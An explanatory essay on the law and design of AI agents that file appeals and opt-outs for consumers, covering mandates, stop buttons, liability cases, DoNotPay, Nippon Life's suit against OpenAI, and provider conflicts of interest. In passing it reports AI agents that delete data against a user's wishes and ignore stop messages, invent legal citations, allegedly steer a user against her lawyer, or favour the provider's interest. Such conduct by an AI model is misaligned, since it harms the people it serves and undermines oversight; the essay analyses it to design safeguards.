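A cap limits the damage from an error but doesn't prevent the error. With a limit of one appeal and five follow-up messages, a faulty program can't send 500, but one wrong appeal may be enough to harm Ana's case. Zhou and Zhang note that a program that gets no confirmation may repeat something that had already worked. A cap should therefore count attempts as well as confirmed filings, and the software should check whether the first appeal arrived before it sends another.

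An expiry date can fall at a bad time, such as the day before an appeal is due, so the software should warn Ana in advance. If she changes her mind before the agent's access expires, she needs a stop button that cuts it off from outside the agent. Yue's messages, by contrast, went to the same program that was deleting her email.

A log is most useful if a program other than the agent writes it. Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that in two incidents with OpenClaw, it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Ana's log should record the mandate, the exact text and attachments of each message, and what she saw when she approved it.

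A delay before filing gives Ana a chance to check the log and stop a mistake. Under a standing instruction, the provider could send her a copy of each opt-out and wait 24 hours before filing it. Such a wait does almost no harm to an opt-out but could make an appeal late. An insurer could also let people withdraw an appeal within a few days without losing their only chance to appeal, though it has little reason to do so unless a regulator requires it.

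### Ana's mandate and six proposed actions

Ana's mandate for the appeal could fit on one screen. The last column shows who is in a position to enforce each limit.

| Field | Ana's limit | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Appeal the denial of claim 4471 | Insurer and provider |
| Recipient | The insurer's appeals office only | Provider |
| Start | After the surgeon's letter arrives | Provider |
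| Documents | Denial letter, policy, surgeon's letter | Provider |
| Facts | Only what these documents contain or Ana has confirmed | Provider, imperfectly |
| Number | One appeal and five messages about its progress | Insurer and provider |
| Ask first | The final text of the appeal; any other fact or document | Provider; the insurer can require Ana's signature on the text |
| Never | Settle, withdraw the appeal, make threats or complain to anyone else | Insurer for settling and withdrawing; provider for all four |
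| End | January 31, 2027, or earlier if the insurer pays in full or Ana says stop | Insurer and provider |

If two fields apply to the same action, the stricter one wins, which is also how the permission program in Yan's study works. Suppose the software has filed the appeal with Ana's approval and now proposes six further steps:

| Proposed action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the insurer whether the appeal has arrived | Allowed | It is a message about progress, and none of the five has gone out yet |
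| Tell the insurer that the pain began in March, because a pharmacy receipt has that date | Ask | The receipt isn't on the list, and Ana hasn't confirmed the date |
| Send X-rays that the claims handler has requested | Ask | They are a new document |
| Accept 60% of the bill | Forbidden | Ana has ruled out settling |
| Complain to the state regulator because the insurer is late | Forbidden | Ana has ruled out complaints, and the regulator isn't a listed recipient |
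| Enter her bank details on a page linked from an email that claims to be from the insurer | Forbidden | The page isn't a listed recipient, even if the email is genuine |

Ana can still do the things that the software is forbidden to do. The software should pass on the 60% offer, and she can accept it herself. It can also tell her that the insurer is late and that she has a right to complain.

A seventh action would be harder to classify. Suppose the software asks about the appeal's progress and adds, "If we hear nothing by Friday, we will go to the regulator." A simple check would let the message through because the recipient, the claim number and the count are all correct. But the message contains a threat, so a person or another program has to read the text. For routine messages, the provider could avoid this problem by using a fixed sentence in which the software fills in only the claim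 number.

The insurer can enforce its share of the limits only if it receives the mandate in a form its computers can check. South and colleagues warn that relying on another party in this way creates a critical point of failure. In Ana's case, that party is her opponent, the insurer, which gains from a cheap settlement and so has little incentive to check whether the software was allowed to agree to it. Ana should still send the insurer the limit, because it could then hardly claim to have believed that the software was allowed to settle.

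The provider has to enforce limits on what the software does before a message reaches the insurer, including what it reads, what it discloses and whom else it contacts. If Ana runs an open-source agent on her own laptop, she has to set up those limits and the stop button herself.

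## Who answers for a wrong or harmful filing?

In the United States, the person whose right was at stake usually bears the loss first. If Ana's software misses a deadline or cites an invented case, the insurer or the judge will hold it against her, and she then has to try to recover the loss from the provider. No one seems to have recovered the value of a lost claim from an AI provider in a reported case yet, so the best guide is older case law about lawyers.

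For the three failures below, the likely results are:

| Failure | Ana | Provider | Model developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The appeal arrives too late | Loses the appeal and probably the right to sue | May owe her its value if it had agreed to file | Probably owes nothing | Loses nothing |
| The appeal contains invented facts or cases | Loses credibility, and in court may have to pay a penalty | May owe her for careless work | Unsettled | Spends time and legal fees it may not recover |
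| The software deletes data she wanted to keep | Loses the data | May owe her compensation, but perhaps not much | Probably owes nothing in the US | Probably owes nothing if it made the required checks |

### A missed deadline

In *Lisa Gayle v. United Parcel Service*, Judge Wilkinson (2005) describes the first failure in a case handled by human lawyers. Gayle had 180 days to appeal the loss of her disability benefits, and she hired a law firm about six weeks after the denial. The firm mistakenly believed either that it had appealed or that it had passed the file to another firm. By the time anyone noticed, the appeal was almost two months late.

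The benefit plan refused to consider Gayle's late appeal, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. She couldn't sue the plan either, because she had not completed its internal appeal. The judges reasoned that she had freely chosen her law firm, so its mistake counted against her, and any remaining dispute was between her and her lawyers. A shorter delay may not help. In the Seventh Circuit's *Edwards v. Briggs & Stratton Plan* (2011), a woman lost her claim because her appeal was 11 days late.

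A court would probably be at least as strict with Ana. If the software is her tool, the mistake is her own, and if the provider is her agent, the reasoning in Gayle's case applies. The exceptions are narrow, but one can help a person who filed something defective before the deadline, so a weak appeal sent on the last day may help her more than a good one sent the day after. The insurer may also choose to accept a late appeal, but a court won't force it to just because her representative was careless.

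Ana could then sue the provider if it had agreed to file on time. In most US states, a client who sues a lawyer over a lost case has to show that she would probably have won it. Insurers on the federal marketplace reverse only about a third of the denials that patients appeal. If courts apply the same test to filing services, a patient with average odds would recover nothing, even if the provider admitted its mistake. Ana would need good evidence that her appeal would have succeeded, such as her surgeon's letter. English courts can instead award a share of the loss based on the lost chance, so a patient who lost a one-in-three chance of avoiding a £20,000 bill would get about £6,700. The provider's terms of service may also limit what it owes.

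The provider of a general chatbot that only drafted the letter has a better defense, since it never agreed to send anything. If another company developed the model, Ana's case against that company is weaker still. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the two sides have no contract.

### Invented cases and invented facts

Courts expect people who represent themselves to check that the cases they cite exist, and have penalized several who didn't:

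- A federal judge in Illinois fined a woman $5,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026).
- A man in Michigan received a penalty after a judge had warned him to verify his citations, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025).
- An Arizona court struck out a man's brief over six inaccurate citations and ordered him to pay his sibling's legal fees, according to Mealey's *Arizona Court Hits Pro Se Appellant With Attorney Fees For AI Errors* (2026).
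- A married couple in California must pay their opponents' legal fees for an appeal, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

Good faith is not necessarily a defense. The Arizona Mirror's *Arizona Court of Appeals* quotes a ruling that accepting such a defense would "legitimize reckless indifference to the truth". In *Shibata v. Kotchka*, apparently the same case, the Arizona Court of Appeals also treated the appellant's arguments as abandoned and upheld the lower court's order, which may harm a person much more than a fine.

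Some judges are more lenient. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases involving AI mistakes in a year. Six involved people without lawyers, none of whom received a large fine. Another California court gave only a warning, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Sanctions*.

A client who supplies invented text is at risk even with a lawyer. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case in which a client seemed to have helped generate the false citations. The judge fined the lead lawyer and permanently dismissed the clients' claims.

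An insurer can't fine Ana for citing an invented case in her internal appeal. But the citation gives the insurer a reason to distrust the rest of the letter, and it stays in the file that a court may later read. An invented fact is more dangerous, because an insurer that pays based on a false date for the start of her knee pain may demand the money back from Ana, even if the software made up the date. She wouldn't be guilty of fraud or perjury if she honestly believed the date was right, but that would be harder to prove if she had signed the letter without reading it.

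### What DoNotPay promised

The main US action against a provider of automated legal help, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against DoNotPay, concerned the company's advertising. DoNotPay called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company promised "ironclad" demand letters and the ability to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website also displayed praise attributed to the Los Angeles Times that came from a high-school student's opinion piece.

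The FTC alleged that the product did much less. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault could enter only a short phrase about what had happened, and the chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply to any further question. It then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. Employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of most of the legal features, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so.

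DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as tests by qualified people using methods the profession accepts. The order lasts for at least 20 years.

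An FTC case over deceptive advertising gives providers a reason to test their software before they advertise it, but does little for someone who has lost a claim. The FTC may use the money it collects for refunds, but a subscriber who lost $5,000 because of a useless letter would have to sue separately. A provider that promises very little could also avoid such a case even if its letters were just as bad.

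### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

A US insurer that received a user's legal filings is trying to make an AI company pay for them. In a complaint in federal court in Chicago, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped Graciela Dela Torre reopen a disability dispute she had settled in January 2024. A year after the settlement, her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen the dispute. She showed his message to ChatGPT, which allegedly responded that he was manipulating her. She then fired her lawyers.

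A judge refused to reopen the case in February 2025, but Dela Torre brought the insurer, Nippon, into a second lawsuit. By Nippon's count, she filed 44 motions and similar papers in that lawsuit, as well as 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof. One filing cited an invented case, *Carr v. Gateway*, which ChatGPT also described when Nippon asked about it.

Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

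- *Interference with a contract*, because ChatGPT allegedly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- *Abuse of process*, because it allegedly helped her use the courts to harass the insurer.
- *Practicing law without a license*, because it gave her legal advice and drafted her court papers.

The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and can't practice law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The case was still pending on October 9, and no ruling seems to have followed.

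Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while saying the chatbot lacks the knowledge and intent needed for liability. These positions seem compatible, since a law book can also help someone without intending anything, although a book doesn't read a person's letters and draft a motion about them. Nippon replies to OpenAI that the company is responsible for its tool and knew about the conversations through its monitoring.

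Nippon's own dates weaken the first claim. On January 3, 2025, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and she began using ChatGPT for legal help around January 7. So ChatGPT didn't give her the idea, though it may have made her plan much easier to carry out.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about a badly designed product, because OpenAI did not build ChatGPT to give legal information without practicing law. This describes the problem well, but US product liability law mainly compensates injuries and property damage, not an opponent's legal fees.

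The licensing claim could matter most for people like Ana. If Nippon won that claim, her insurer might be able to sue the provider of the software that helped her appeal, even if the appeal had merit. Nippon's legal costs may be real, but a judge can restrict a person who repeatedly makes bad filings. An order against OpenAI would also take legal help away from people in Illinois who use it sensibly.

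### Who may give legal help?

State bans on practicing law without a license can cover more than representing someone in court. Illinois courts, for example, count preparing court papers and giving clients legal advice as practicing law. Kalish thinks a friend who had helped Dela Torre as ChatGPT did would clearly have broken the law. Illinois also has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which seems to fit OpenAI better, but Nippon didn't rely on it.

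These rules protect people who can't judge the help they are getting. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court defended licensing as protection against the mistakes and ignorance of "pretenders". If the FTC is right, DoNotPay's customers are a modern example of people who need that protection. A lawyer must also keep a client's secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, or risk losing their license.

But most people who need a lawyer don't get one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For them, the alternative to software is often no help at all. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. The rules may also protect lawyers' incomes, since the profession was facing new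 competition from corporations by the late 1800s.

Germany also restricts legal services but leaves more room for technology companies. A company can register as a debt collector and give legal advice connected with the claims it collects. In 2019 the Federal Court of Justice allowed such a company to use a website to enforce tenants' claims against landlords who charged too much rent. In 2021 the court held that an online contract generator was not providing a legal service, because it assembled standard clauses from a user's answers without examining an individual case. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model that analyzes Ana's denial letter.

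Registered German collectors must carry liability insurance of at least €250,000 per claim. For routine appeals and complaints, requiring insurance seems better than a ban, because the person can get help and someone can pay if it goes wrong. England and Wales are more permissive. Anyone may give legal advice, and the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting a court case, for authorized people.

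Another approach is to let users sue. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that in early 2026 New York legislators were advancing a bill that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Unlike Nippon's suit, these suits would compensate the people who had relied on the advice.

### A deletion Ana never wanted

Suppose Ana asks her software to get the location data deleted from her pictures on an online photo service, and the software requests the deletion of everything. If California's privacy act applies and no exception does, the company has to erase the photos permanently from its active systems. It also has to tell its contractors, and any company it sold the photos to or shared them with, to delete them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations let the company keep copies in backups until it next restores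 or uses those backups, so Ana may get her photos back if she notices quickly. But the section on deletion doesn't require the company to restore them.

The company must verify Ana's identity before deleting her data, and investigate further if it suspects fraud on her account. It may also ask for a separate confirmation that she wants the deletion, but it doesn't have to. Software with her password could pass all these checks.

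If the company made the required checks, Ana would struggle to show that it did anything wrong. If it skipped them, the state could fine it, but she wouldn't receive the money. The privacy act lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches, so she would have to rely on contract or negligence law.

Whether she can recover her loss from the provider depends again on its role. If it acted as her agent, it went beyond her instructions and may owe her compensation. A court might still award little for family photos, because they have almost no market value. If she used the software as her own tool, she would have to show that the provider broke its contract or sold her a defective product.

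EU law gives people more protection here for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover the destruction of data that a person doesn't use for work. Someone who lost photos because of defective software could claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and sometimes from the developer of a defective model inside it. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help a person whose software missed an appeal deadline.

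### Duties of a provider that acts as agent

A provider that is Ana's agent owes her the same loyalty as her brother Luis would, and must also take reasonable care. A company that only sells her a tool usually owes her less.

In California, an authorized agent must also follow security rules and may use the consumer's information only for her requests, verification and fraud prevention (section 7063(c) and (d)). This limit on use covers information the agent collects about her as well as what she provides. A filing service could use Ana's email address to help a shop find her record, or investigate whether someone had forged her signature. It couldn't use a shop's reply to send her advertisements or sell a list of the shops she uses.

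The state can probably fine an agent that breaks these rules. According to FindLaw, fines under the privacy act apply to any business, service provider, contractor "or other person", with a maximum of $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional. If the agency counted each user as one violation, as it did with Honda, a service that used 2,000 people's data for advertising could owe $5 million, or $15 million if the violations were intentional. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* also says that when several parties are responsible for a violation, each is liable for the whole amount. An advertising company that arranged this with the service might therefore have to pay too.

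### When the provider's interests differ from Ana's

A service can have a conflict of interest even with data limits in place. Suppose it charges $2 per opt-out, and only 60 of the 200 companies on Ana's list have any data about her. It earns $400 if it writes to all 200, but $120 if it first checks which companies have her data and writes only to those. Charging per filing isn't disloyal if Ana knows the price and agrees to it, but the service shouldn't send filings it knows are useless. A flat fee would remove the incentive to send them, though it might tempt the service to do too little.

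Paying by results creates a different conflict. Suppose the insurer refuses a $20,000 surgery bill and then offers $12,000. The provider takes 30% of whatever Ana recovers. If she refuses, she has a 70% chance of getting the full amount and otherwise gets nothing, and the provider spends $1,500 on staff time for the next round.

| | Ana's average result | Provider's average result |
|---|---|---|
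| Accept the offer | $8,400 | $3,600 |
| Refuse it | $9,800 | $2,700 |

The provider does better if Ana accepts, even though she would do better on average by refusing. She might still prefer the certain money, but the provider should show her both figures and tell her about its own interest before she decides.

A payment from the insurer's competitor is worse. If a rival pays the provider $50 for every complaint it files against Ana's insurer, the provider has a reason to complain even when a phone call would solve the problem. Under US agency law, an agent generally may not take such a payment without the principal's informed consent. If the provider takes the money secretly, Ana may be able to claim it even if the complaint did her no harm. Her complaint could still be valid, so the payment alone shouldn't let the insurer ignore it.

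Several scholars want loyalty rules that don't depend on whether a company is legally an agent. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that designers should consider whose interests a system serves, because people expect loyalty from the lawyers and doctors such systems may replace. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader legal duty that would stop companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of those who trust them.

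Lina Khan and David Pozen challenged a similar idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They doubted that a company that profits from its users' data could be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Their objection is strong against a chatbot that depends on advertising, but weaker against a filing service that earns only a flat subscription fee.

A duty of loyalty would also be easier to enforce if regulators could test whether the software was loyal. They could give it pairs of invented cases that differed only in which choice paid the provider more. If the software repeatedly recommended settling when the provider gained from a settlement, and continuing the case when the provider didn't, regulators would have evidence of disloyalty without proving that anyone intended it.
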